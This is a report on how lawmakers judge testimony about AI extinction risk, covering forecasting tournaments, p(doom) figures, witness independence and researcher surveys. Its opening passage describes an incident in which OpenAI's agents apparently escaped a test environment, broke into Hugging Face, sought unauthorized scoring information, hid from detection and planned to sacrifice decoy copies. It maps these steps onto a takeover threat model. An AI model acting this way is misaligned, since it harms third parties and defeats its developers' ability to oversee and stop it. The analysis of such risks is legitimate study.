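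The Hugging Face break-in was harder to dismiss. It began as a test, but nobody scripted the agents' attack on an outside company, and the victim was real. In September 2026, as Congress took up the subject, the skeptics quoted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* questioned people's motives, and none was quoted as denying that the break-in happened. Senator Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser, shared posts asking whether Jacob Coxon had coordinated his resignation with non-profits. Taylor Budowich of a pro-Trump advocacy group called demands for regulation "naked political activism".

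People who fear extinction can answer Lofgren without relying on any test. If AI kills everybody, nobody will be left to examine the evidence, so a legislature that waits for a demonstrated extinction will never act on the risk. The odds formula supports this reply. AI would almost certainly not have caused extinction by now, whether or not superintelligence would kill everyone later. The fact that it hasn't therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely reassure anyone.

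The reply is correct, but someone who warned that a new particle accelerator would destroy the Earth could give the same one. It shows only that lawmakers cannot demand evidence of the final outcome. They can still demand evidence for the steps that would lead there, and Lofgren's standard becomes reasonable if she applies it to those steps. If someone predicts that AI systems will deceive their developers or escape from test environments, people can check that claim in time.

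### What the Hugging Face case supports

The argument for extinction in the first section of this report can be broken into such steps.

| Step in the argument | What the Hugging Face case adds |
|---|---|
| Somebody builds superintelligence | Very little: the agents were good at hacking, which is one skill among many |
| Training leaves the system with goals that its developers did not intend | Some support: the agents went after information on scoring in ways OpenAI had not authorized, though OpenAI had set them to work on hacking |
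| The system gets past its safeguards | Strong support as regards the safeguards of 2026, but better ones might hold |
| Its developers fail to notice in time | Strong support: OpenAI missed the escape for days |
| The system resists attempts to stop it | Weak support: the agents took steps to avoid detection, but OpenAI contained them |
| It gains enough power to overcome all human opposition | None |
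| It uses that power in a way that kills everyone | None |

Casar's complaint about security errors weakens the third row less than it seems to. If OpenAI had built its test environment properly, the agents might have stayed inside, so ordinary engineering could prevent many incidents like this one. But people will presumably also make mistakes when they test more capable systems, and the argument for extinction risk is consistent with such mistakes.

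The plan to "sacrifice" some agents as decoys would fit the idea that AI systems will resist being switched off. That idea rests on the claim that a system usually cannot reach its goal once it is switched off, and losing a few copies could protect the rest so that they can still reach it. However, the agents' messages are text that models produced during a hacking exercise, and people disagree about how much such text reveals about what drives a system's behavior.

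The empty rows limit how far the incident should move anybody. Suppose a senator gives a 50% chance that somebody builds superintelligence, 40% that it then escapes control, 50% that nobody can stop it after that, and 50% that it then kills everyone. The chance of extinction is

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5%.

If the Hugging Face case triples the odds of an escape from control, the probability of escape rises from 40% to about 67%, and the chance of extinction to about 8%. Even if the incident convinced the senator that escape was certain, the chance of extinction would only reach 12.5%, because the other three figures haven't changed. A senator who had started with a 10% chance of escape and agreed on everything else would go from about 1.3% to 3.1%, a smaller rise in percentage points but a larger proportional change. The incident should therefore matter most to people who doubted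 that AI systems would ever escape their developers' control. It should matter much less to someone who always expected an escape but thinks people would regain control before anyone died.

Blumenthal asked the most useful question in any of the letters, which was about how often such incidents happen. *Time* had quoted an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. Blumenthal asked Altman to list and describe every case in which the company's agents had escaped containment and engaged in unauthorized activities. He didn't ask how many tests had ended without an escape, so even a complete list would not give him a rate.

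## Past predictions and stated probabilities

A legislator who cannot judge an argument about superintelligence can still check how often the person making it has been right. Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the best evidence a novice could get. A legislator can also ask a witness for a probability, which is easier to compare with what other witnesses say and what the witness's employer does.

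### Questions about earlier predictions

Lawmakers hardly ever asked witnesses how their earlier predictions about AI had turned out. Nobody on Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights did so in December 2025, although Lord Alton came close when he asked two professors, Yampolskiy and Mollick, how their positions on AI had developed over their careers. Yampolskiy said that his 2003 application to doctoral programs had been "all about using AI to help humanity", and that he had since realized the technology could also cause tremendous harm. Mollick said that AI had moved from the edge of his work to the center. Neither mentioned a forecast of his own, and the next question was whether big tech could regulate itself.

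In Washington in May 2023, Blumenthal vouched for Marcus's record without examining it, introducing him as well known for "anticipating many of the current limitations decades in advance", according to Hendrix. Marcus then told the senators that AI as capable as people was perhaps fifty years off, though he offered the figure only as a guess. Correctly identifying what today's systems cannot do does not show that someone knows when later systems will do it. Nobody can check the guess until the 2070s, but Marcus had named planning and reasoning as weaknesses of the systems of the time. By December 2026 AP was describing models that solved complex, multistep problems on their own, so a senator should probably trust the guess less now than in 2023.

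Blumenthal confronted Altman with an earlier sentence of his that described superhuman machine intelligence as a threat to humanity's existence. Altman wrote it in 2015, several months before OpenAI existed. He had no AI company to promote at the time, so the sentence is better evidence of his real opinion than anything he said as OpenAI's chief executive. But Blumenthal also offered him a milder reading of it, and Altman responded by talking about jobs. He said people should think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature" and that he was very optimistic about the jobs of the future.

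Altman neither repeated nor withdrew his sentence from 2015, even when Marcus prompted him to name his worst fear. Blumenthal then gave the floor to Hawley. If Blumenthal had asked Altman whether he still believed what he had written, the senators could have compared his answer with his company's plans.

### The Olympiad forecast

In that session, Lord Murray of Blidworth, a Conservative member of the British committee, asked the witnesses what effects they expected from AI over the next ten years and "what degree of certainty" they attached to their forecasts.

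Yampolskiy said that prediction markets put the arrival of human-level AI between 2027 and 2030, and that "probably a 90% chance of that happening within that timeframe is reasonable". He had just mentioned human-level AI, superintelligence and mass unemployment, so it is unclear what "that" covered. He added that people often take decades to adopt an invention, as they did with video calls. Murray did not ask what the 90% referred to and instead asked how to stop superintelligence.

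Mollick answered the question about certainty by pointing to how badly others had predicted AI progress. His example was an AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, which forecasters in 2022 had thought very unlikely. His figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 80 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accuracy in forecasting contests. The other 89 were experts, most of them in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

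Mollick's account was accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the same figure he did for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, where he had said 8%. His statement that the systems "got a gold medal" was slightly loose, since the contest is for school pupils and the companies ran their systems on the same problems. OpenAI claimed "gold medal-level performance" in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access, in an announcement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*.

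The tournament included three other questions about AI's scores on standard tests. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to the result AI systems achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
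| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. A legislator could use the odds formula to work out how far these results favor the experts' view. On the Olympiad, the experts gave the actual outcome about 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and on the other three tests between 2.2 and 3.5 times. The four results are not independent, because the same improvements in language models lifted all four scores, and anyone who failed to foresee them was likely to miss on every test. Multiplying the ratios as if they were independent would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. The right ratio is much smaller, and may not be far above the ratio for a single test.

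The experts may also have done better on AI because they were enthusiastic about their own field. In the same tournament, experts also expected faster progress on climate technology than superforecasters did, and were less accurate as a result. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Experts also expected more progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and both groups expected far too much.

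The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 of the 172 questions whose answers were known. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue, but each group's median forecast was much more accurate than its typical member's. This somewhat supports Yampolskiy's decision to cite prediction markets instead of his own judgment.

### From short-range accuracy to extinction

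Participants in the tournament also estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median estimate for all causes together was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. For extinction caused by AI, the AI experts' median was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant, between participants' accuracy on the resolved short-range questions and their estimates of long-term risk. A clear link would have helped legislators weigh conflicting testimony about extinction. The institute concluded that short-range accuracy so far gives only limited evidence about whose long-range estimates to believe. The test was small, and many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI,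 so a link could still appear when the next batch of questions comes due in 2030.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts over the long range but not the short range. These people also overestimated how much long-range AI risk other participants saw. Neither side moved the other much in four months of discussion, even though the organizers offered incentives for persuasive arguments. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views when events were unlikely to embarrass them.

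This explanation applies to the skeptics too, since they didn't change their views either. A person can also honestly agree with the skeptics about 2025 and disagree with them about 2100. The main dispute is about what happens once machines greatly outperform people, and no forecast about a mathematics contest is direct evidence about that.

Some of the gap between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% may also reflect who agreed to take part. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But some forecasters with strong records see far more risk than the superforecasters did. Samotsvety, a small team known for winning forecasting competitions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming that no catastrophe came before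 such AI existed. The figures aren't directly comparable because a takeover need not kill everyone, but a legislator who wanted to follow the best forecasters would still have to choose between the two groups.

For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk to find out what would change their minds. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for the questions that would shift their views the most and could be answered by 2030. They expected one of the best of these questions to close only about one percentage point of the gap. Lawmakers who plan to wait a few years to see who was right may therefore find that both sides' views have barely changed.

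### Failed forecasts on both sides

People who worry about AI have also made predictions that failed, usually by expecting the technology to change the world sooner than it did. In 2016 Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years. Hospitals still employ large numbers of radiologists, and Hinton has since said he was right about the direction but wrong about the timing. Yudkowsky, whose book Sir Desmond Swayne held up to the British committee, wrote as a young man that he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He has disowned much of what he wrote in those years, but leaving out the embarrassing predictions would make the record much less useful.

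Amodei's July 2023 warning about biological weapons is harder to score. The two to three years he named have ended without a known attack of this kind, but he was predicting what AI would be able to do, not what anyone would do with it. His "substantial risk" could also mean 10% or 60%. Senators could have checked his prediction if he had given them a probability and named a test of the ability.

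The skeptics' worst errors were about what machines could do, while the worriers' were more often about how soon the effects would follow. The delay in those effects reassures lawmakers more about jobs than about extinction. AI replaces workers slowly partly because employers must decide to buy it, reorganize around it and accept the legal risk. A system that had escaped its developers' control would not have to wait for employers to adopt it, though it might meet other obstacles.

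Kokotajlo's record is one of the most useful for a legislator to examine. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, he published a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026. Chatbots became popular roughly as he expected, but he predicted that AI would not match expert players of the board game Diplomacy until 2025, and Meta announced a system that played at a strong human level in 2022. A council member in New York could have asked him which parts he got wrong and how he had changed his methods since.

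Former insiders also gave the New York council some forecasts that can soon be tested. OhmyNews' *"AI 인류 장악 확률 33%"... 이조차 낙관적이라는 연구원의 증언*, a South Korean report on the hearing, quotes Coxon as saying that AI systems "next year are going to be very powerful". He also said that AI companies had aimed to build an automated AI researcher by about 2027 or 2028. If no company has one by the end of 2028, council members will have reason to trust his sense of timing less. CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* reported his best-known claim, that AI could destroy humanity by 2030. That claim is much less useful as a test because humanity's survival past 2030 would not disprove that AI "could" have destroyed it.

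### Why nobody has a record on extinction

Forecasters normally build a record by making many predictions of the same sort. A weather forecaster who says there is a 30% chance of rain on a hundred days should see rain on about thirty of them. Extinction can happen only once, and even its absence would be weak evidence of who had been right.

Suppose humanity reaches 2100 without AI having killed everyone. The superforecasters gave this outcome a probability of 99.62% and the AI experts 97%. The likelihood ratio is

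0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03

in the superforecasters' favor, which is almost nothing after a wait of more than seventy years. Survival would count heavily only against extreme forecasts. Someone who had given a 99% chance of extinction by 2100 would have given survival 1%, and the ratio against that person would be about 100 to 1. Moderate estimates such as 3% or 10% are therefore nearly impossible to refute, and that gives a legislator no reason to think they are accurate.

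### The scale from one to ten

Swayne called the right to life the most fundamental human right, then asked Yampolskiy and Mollick to rate their concern from one to ten. When Yampolskiy answered eleven, Swayne asked whether to stock up and build a bunker. Yampolskiy replied that bunkers do not help and that the only way to win was "not to play the game". Mollick rated his concern at four or five.

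Such a rating mixes how likely a person thinks a disaster is, how bad it would be, and how anxious the person tends to be. Someone who thought extinction had a 1% chance could reasonably answer ten, because everybody would die. Mollick's five therefore doesn't mean that he saw a 50% chance of disaster. His explanation was more informative than his number. He told members to heed the people at eleven because he did not "necessarily need to be right" when the possible outcome was the destruction of the world.

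Yampolskiy joked that the average concern level on the panel was "around eight". Eight is the average of eleven and five, but no witness held that opinion, and a committee report that used the figure would have hidden the disagreement that members had invited the two men to explain. Nobody on the committee asked either man to estimate the probability of extinction, though Yampolskiy had given his estimate in public many times.

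### What p(doom) can and cannot mean

Researchers use the term p(doom) for a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that "doom" means literal extinction to some people and the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control to others. It gives Yampolskiy's figure as 99.99%, while *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives it as 99%. These figures are less than one percentage point apart, but they correspond to odds of 9,999 to 1 and 99 to 1.

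Figures also change meaning as reporters and campaigners repeat them. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance that AI's future would go "really, really badly", which might include outcomes that most people survive. AP's report on what Congress might do gives his figure shortly before quoting someone who said the companies were telling the government there was "a good chance that human life ends". A legislator reading quickly could think Amodei had put the chance of extinction at 25%.

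One person can sincerely give several different probabilities. The senator from the discussion of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, gave a 50% chance that somebody builds superintelligence, 40% that it then escapes control, 50% that nobody can stop it, and 50% that it then kills everyone.

| What the senator is asked | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will superintelligence escape control? | 0.5 × 0.4 | 20% |
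| Will it escape and prove unstoppable? | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 10% |
| Will it cause human extinction? | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 5% |
| Will it cause extinction, if somebody builds it? | 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 10% |

A witness who says "20%" and another who says "5%" may hold the same beliefs, so a legislator should ask what event each number refers to, by what date, and whether it assumes that governments do nothing.

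How the question is asked can matter even more. In a survey that accompanied the tournament, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute wrote in a discussion of the announcement that the size of the effect had surprised the team, though he thought it probably affected the tournament's regular participants less. Who is asked matters too. At a public event at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of AI causing extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 40% to 60%, compared with 5% in the survey of AI researchers that the question came from. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to who attends such events, and partly to changes in the wording and the two years between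 the surveys.

Hinton, who recently put the chance at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability, himself included, is "really just making a wild guess". A p(doom) is therefore a report of how worried an informed person is, in a form that other people can use in a calculation. It is not a measurement, even when it is given to two decimal places.

A stated probability can still be useful in a hearing. If an executive says 20%, a member can ask why the company is continuing, and if a skeptic says the risk is negligible, a member can ask whether that means one in a hundred or one in a million. A number also makes it easier to find the step in the argument where two witnesses disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned. Studying the arguments may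 make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to study them. A legislator could ask skeptical witnesses which of the standard arguments they have read and where they think those arguments fail.

### Menin's demand for a number

In October 2026 Julie Menin asked the four company officials at the New York hearing to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario", according to KSAT. Dwyer of OpenAI answered, "I don't know", and added that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was "remotely acceptable". Menin called the reply "flippant at best". Dwyer repeated that the percentage didn't matter and said the important thing was OpenAI's commitment to safety.

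Less than ten months earlier, Mollick had admitted that he could not measure the chance of a massively destructive superintelligence, and Lord Alton had called his reply "honest and candid". Mollick received thanks, while the other witness, who had also said they didn't know, received a rebuke.

The settings explain some of the difference. Alton was courteous to every witness, while the company officials had already frustrated Menin with indirect answers, including on who is liable when AI causes deaths. The speaker's interest in the product also matters. People expect a drug company to know how dangerous its drug is, but they don't expect the same of a business professor who studies other people's products. If OpenAI does not know how likely its systems are to cause a catastrophe, that is itself a reason for alarm.

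Menin probably used the word "flippant" because Dwyer claimed that the number did not matter. Press accounts attribute this claim only to Dwyer, but Menin objected to all four companies' answers. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’ in NYC hearing* (2026) quotes her as concluding that none of them could "quantify the risk of something cataclysmic happening", which she called "troubling at best". The lack of a number seems to have bothered her whichever company was answering, and Dwyer's dismissal of the question seems to have made it worse.

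Menin had good reason to treat Dwyer's remark differently from Mollick's. Mollick had also told lawmakers not to depend on his number, but he wanted them to take a danger more seriously than he did himself, and he gained nothing if they agreed. When Dwyer gave similar advice, she asked the council to trust her employer's commitment to safety instead.

Dwyer's argument was better than Menin allowed, though. If a 1% chance of catastrophe is already too high, a company doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 1% or 20% to conclude that it should stop. But to proceed, it does need to know that the risk is below whatever limit it accepts. Dwyer said OpenAI should have an "extremely strong case" for human control before training a model, and that is also a claim about probability. Menin could have asked what limit OpenAI uses and what evidence shows that its current models are below it,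 which would have been harder to evade than a request for a single number.

Turner, the former Google DeepMind researcher, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three", according to *At NYC's AI hearing, ex-lab insiders warn humanity may lose control of AI* (Stan, 2026). OhmyNews put his 33% in its headline. The number was more newsworthy than "I don't know", but Turner had no better way of measuring the risk than Dwyer did. If chairs scold witnesses for admitting ignorance, more witnesses will give numbers, including some who know less than those who refused.

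In his December 2026 speech, Senator Sanders argued for action without relying on a probability estimate. He conceded that his critics might be right that AI will develop safely, but said he would rather take precautions, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% would mean about 30 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people, so a legislator could think the danger deserves attention without accepting the higher estimates. The decision is harder when a precaution would mean giving up large benefits. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines what chance of catastrophe a government that cared about everyone's welfare should accept in return for faster growth. A senator who thinks advanced AI would cure diseases and raise incomes faces the same question about a ban on superintelligence, and might reasonably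 answer it differently at 0.38% than at 25%.

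## Agreement among witnesses

Legislators who could not check any one witness's estimate often looked at how many witnesses agreed. In July 2023 Blumenthal told Amodei, Bengio and Russell that many other experts with first-hand knowledge had raised the same threat of extinction. Witnesses also appealed to agreement, as when Mark Beall told the House China committee in June 2025 that Nobel laureates "speak in unison" about the danger. Beall's claim leaves out LeCun, who disagrees with his fellow Turing Award winners Hinton and Bengio but has no Nobel Prize.

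In April 2026 Sanders convened a panel whose four speakers all agreed that Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% for the risk was not overstated. Sanders organized the event himself, though some machine-written summaries call it a committee hearing, where the other party can normally invite a witness. That September he held a briefing with Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for forecasting when AI will transform the economy. Because the briefing was closed, outsiders cannot tell whether the three disagreed about anything.

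The April panel's answer was also less of an agreement than it sounds. Someone who puts the risk at 15% and someone who puts it at 95% can both say that Hinton has not overstated it. The speakers were also reacting to a famous colleague's estimate, and people's estimates tend to drift toward a number they have just heard. Sanders could have learned more by asking each speaker to write down a probability before the event.

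### One sentence, many signatures

The most often quoted agreement is the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published in May 2023. It said that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Altman and Amodei signed it, as did Hinton and Bengio. Krueger later told the Canadian ethics committee that he had initiated it.

The one-sentence Statement on AI Risk contains no probability, date or policy. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and one who puts it at 90% could both sincerely sign it, because even a 1% chance of everyone dying would deserve priority. Altman and Krueger both supported it, yet Krueger wants governments to close the factories that make the chips Altman's company depends on. The signatures are strong evidence that many leading researchers and executives take extinction seriously,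 but almost no evidence of how likely they think it is.

Witnesses repeated the sentence so often that a member could easily have counted it several times. In December 2025, the Canadian committee heard from Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, the chief executive and chief technology officer of Conjecture, an AI safety company. They each read the sentence aloud in full, a few minutes apart, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics* (2025). Leahy credited it to "Nobel Prize-winning AI scientists", although Hinton won his prize in 2024, after signing it. Leahy also said that the risk came from superintelligence, a word the sentence does not contain. In February 2026, Krueger and Aguirre also cited the statement. Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois then quoted Aguirre's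 written claim that the heads of three AI companies had signed "a statement that advanced AI poses an extinction risk to humanity".

A member who attended both sittings therefore heard about the statement five times. Suppose the statement warrants a likelihood ratio of 3, which would raise a member's probability from 10% to 25%. Multiplying by 3 at every mention would give 3⁵ = 243 and raise it to 96%, although all five mentions concern one event. Blumenthal may have made a milder version of this mistake. Amodei, Bengio and Russell had all signed the statement eight weeks before they testified, so some of the "other experts" who seemed to confirm their warnings had probably signed it too.

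Legislators in different countries can also get their views from the same source. Leahy advises ControlAI, which Alfour helped found and which helped Lord Fairfax prepare his speech to the House of Lords. Alfour told the Canadian members that ControlAI had engaged lawmakers in Canada, the United States, Britain and the European Union. Leahy asked Canada to recognize publicly that superintelligence poses an extinction risk, and a month later Fairfax asked the British government for much the same thing. This is ordinary campaigning, and ControlAI may be right. But a politician impressed that colleagues in Ottawa and London are making the same request has reason to find out who suggested it to them.

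### The Canadian session of February 2, 2026

Members of the Canadian committee came close to treating the extinction question as settled. After Krueger, Aguirre and Tegmark gave their opening statements, Thériault said that the scientific consensus was "becoming clearer with each committee sitting", according to the ethics committee's *Evidence* (2026). Later, Abdelhaq Sari, a Liberal, said, "We all agree about the risk you have outlined today," and added that the question now was how to intervene.

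Thériault seems to have taken the word "consensus" from Aguirre, who had used it differently. Aguirre wanted a ban on superintelligence to last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. Under that rule, disagreement about its safety would be enough to keep the ban in place, even if scientists did not agree that it was deadly. Thériault spoke as though scientists were converging on the view that superintelligence is dangerous, which is a much stronger claim.

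The three witnesses were not independent sources. Aguirre and Tegmark lead the same campaigning institute, which they probably would not do if they thought the risk was negligible. Tegmark also relied on the others' testimony, referring members three times to what Krueger and Aguirre had said about superintelligence or loss of control. He added his own argument that humans keep other species in zoos because humans are the smartest species, and that machines able to build more machines would be a new species.

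Krueger had studied under Bengio in Montreal but, by his own account, was already worried about extinction when he arrived. He had learned about deep learning from Hinton's online lectures in 2012 and hoped that the experts would have good reasons not to be concerned, but he found that "nobody was really thinking about it". Bengio, by contrast, had expected human-level AI to take decades or longer. Krueger's agreement with Bengio is therefore stronger evidence than a pupil's agreement usually is. However, he formed his view before he trained as an expert, so his expertise shows only that more than a decade in the field did not change his mind.

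Krueger also told members that extinction had long been a taboo subject and that researchers had feared for their careers if they raised it. If he is right, the field's earlier silence was poor evidence that researchers were unworried about the risk. Some of the later warnings may then have come from people who had been worried for years but had kept quiet, so a legislator should not assume that new evidence had persuaded everyone who gave one.

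The witnesses disagreed more about what to do than about the danger. Krueger said that governments should stop companies from building advanced chips and from maintaining the factories that produce them. Aguirre preferred to put controls in the chips, so that authorities could verify how the chips were used and shut them down. When Thériault asked Tegmark whether he agreed, Tegmark said, "I'm not talking about a pause on AI at all." He wanted companies to test products before selling them, as drug companies do. These differences are a small sign that the three had not rehearsed a common position, which makes their agreement about the danger slightly more convincing.

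### Linda Lapointe asks who is missing

Linda Lapointe asked whether women researchers saw the risks differently, the only question that day about whether the committee's witnesses were too narrow a sample. She invited all three men to respond, but only Krueger answered before she moved on to public investment. He said the committee had heard so few women mostly because few work in AI, and named three who share his concerns: Tegan Maharaj of the business school HEC Montréal, Ajeya Cotra and Katja Grace. He acknowledged that there were "different perspectives in the field in general".

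Lapointe had asked whether women tend to see the matter differently, but Krueger showed only that some women agree with him. He could just as easily have named Emily Bender, who dismisses the extinction argument, or Margaret Mitchell, who focuses on the harms AI is causing now.

One of the women he did name, Grace, had relevant data. She leads AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, women were about one in ten of the researchers it contacted in 2023 and answered at about two-thirds of the usual rate. The women who answered generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, than the men did. So the best available answer to Lapointe was "yes, somewhat". The survey also suggests that a committee choosing AI researchers without regard to sex would hear from about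 one woman for every nine men.

Lapointe was right to ask who was missing from the panel, but the more important gap was the lack of anyone who doubted the danger. She would have tested the three men's agreement harder by asking which respected researchers disagreed with them, and why.

### Three witnesses or one

Under the odds formula, the result depends heavily on how a member counts these witnesses. For example, a member might start with a 10% chance that superintelligence would escape human control, then assign a likelihood ratio of 3 to each witness's warning and 1/3 to the testimony of an equally weighty dissenter.

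| How the member counts | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent witnesses | 27:9 | 75% |
| Aguirre and Tegmark as one, Krueger separately | 9:9 | 50% |
| All three as one | 3:9 | 25% |
| Three independent witnesses and one dissenter | 9:9 | 50% |
| All three as one, and one dissenter | 1:9 | 10% |

The witnesses say the same things in the first three rows. The member ends up at 75% or 25% depending on how the member thinks the witnesses came to agree, and a transcript contains only hints about that. A single dissenter would cancel out one independent warning, or all three if they came from one source.

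The most reasonable count is probably between 25% and 50%. Aguirre and Tegmark share an institute, and Krueger reached his view early and apparently without them, but all three now work among people who know each other's arguments well. David Coady, who thinks dependent opinions have some value, would presumably choose a slightly higher figure. The figures of 3 and 1/3 are invented, and a member who trusted the witnesses less would change their view less in every row.

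### How invitations create agreement

The table also assumes that each witness might have given the committee a different view. That is doubtful if the committee knew the witnesses' views before inviting them, and anyone who looked up Krueger, Aguirre or Tegmark would have known theirs.

Suppose that 60% of qualified researchers would warn the committee if the claim were true and 20% if it were false, which gives the same ratio of 3. Three researchers chosen at random would all warn 0.6³ = 21.6% of the time if the claim were true and 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time if it were false, so their unanimity would have a ratio of 27. But a committee that looks for three researchers who will warn can find them either way, because even 20% of a large field is hundreds of people. The ratio for their unanimity is then 1, so the member should stay at 10%. Such a panel can still be worth hearing for its arguments,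 but its lack of disagreement is not an extra reason to believe them.

Witnesses on a panel can end up agreeing even if nobody rigs it. Committees want witnesses who have studied the subject, and people who think extinction is a serious danger are much more likely to study it. Someone who considers it far-fetched will usually work on something else and have little reason to ask to testify. A committee that invites specialists on extinction risk will therefore tend to get worried ones, just as one that invites AI entrepreneurs will tend to get optimists.

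The Canadian study did hear from optimists. At the December sitting Gabriel Hardy, a Conservative, said that witnesses so far seemed to have "very wide-ranging opinions", with some stressing the dangers and others "very positive about the benefits". Lapointe told Leahy and Alfour that the committee usually heard about AI's positive aspects. Neither member named these witnesses, and those who were positive about AI's benefits did not necessarily deny that it could cause extinction. Tegmark himself told the committee that AI had "enormous potential" in medicine.

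In the second hour of the February sitting, members heard from Philippe Dufresne, the privacy commissioner, who wanted stronger powers to enforce privacy law. When Sari told him, "You have reassured me a lot today," they had been discussing the protection of personal data. No one in either hour argued that superintelligence was far off or that its developers could control it. Members heard one of the skeptics' arguments only from Krueger, who was rebutting it. He said that the view of extinction warnings as a "corporate PR stunt" was "demonstrably false", because the worry was decades older than the companies. That is a good argument that the companies did not invent the fear, but it does not show that they never exploit it, and Krueger allowed that their chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

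Some organizers disclose how they chose their speakers. In 2026, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, published interviews with twelve people who work or have worked at leading AI laboratories. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report by SMARTmania, gives Geoffrey Irving's estimate that the chance of extinction is about one half, and Neel Nanda's that it is at least 10%. Palisade said that it had found people through its own contacts, that those who agreed to be interviewed mostly had something to say, and that members of safety teams were overrepresented. A committee could easily publish a similar note about its witnesses.

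### What surveys of researchers add

Researchers can avoid the problem of invitations by putting the same question to a whole field, regardless of its members' views. AI Impacts has come closest, with surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, it wrote to everyone it could find who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, about 20,000 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 who took part. AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026.

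The best-known question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The figures for 2023 come from AI Impacts and from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The figures for 2024 come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

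| | 2023 survey | December 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median answer | 5% | 10% |
| Mean answer | 16.2% | 18.3% |

The median doubled in little more than a year, but opinion probably changed less than that suggests. People who are unsure tend to choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can move from 5% to 10% when only a few people near the middle change their answers. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. The two surveys also had different respondents, and a smaller share of those invited took part in the second.

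A low response rate matters if worried researchers are more likely to reply. AI Impacts addressed this fairly well in 2023. Its invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", it paid people to take part, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so activists did not produce the result.

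However, if people who have hardly considered the subject give the same median as everyone else, much of the survey measures the first impressions of experts in a nearby field. AI Impacts accepts that the answers are unlikely to be reliable forecasts, but argues that they are still useful because they refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. The survey supports that modest conclusion well.

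The 2023 statement seems to have publicized a worry that was already common among researchers. According to AI Impacts, survey respondents in 2016 gave the same median probability of an extremely bad outcome as those in 2023. If researchers had merely picked up their concern from the statement, the median should have risen after it.

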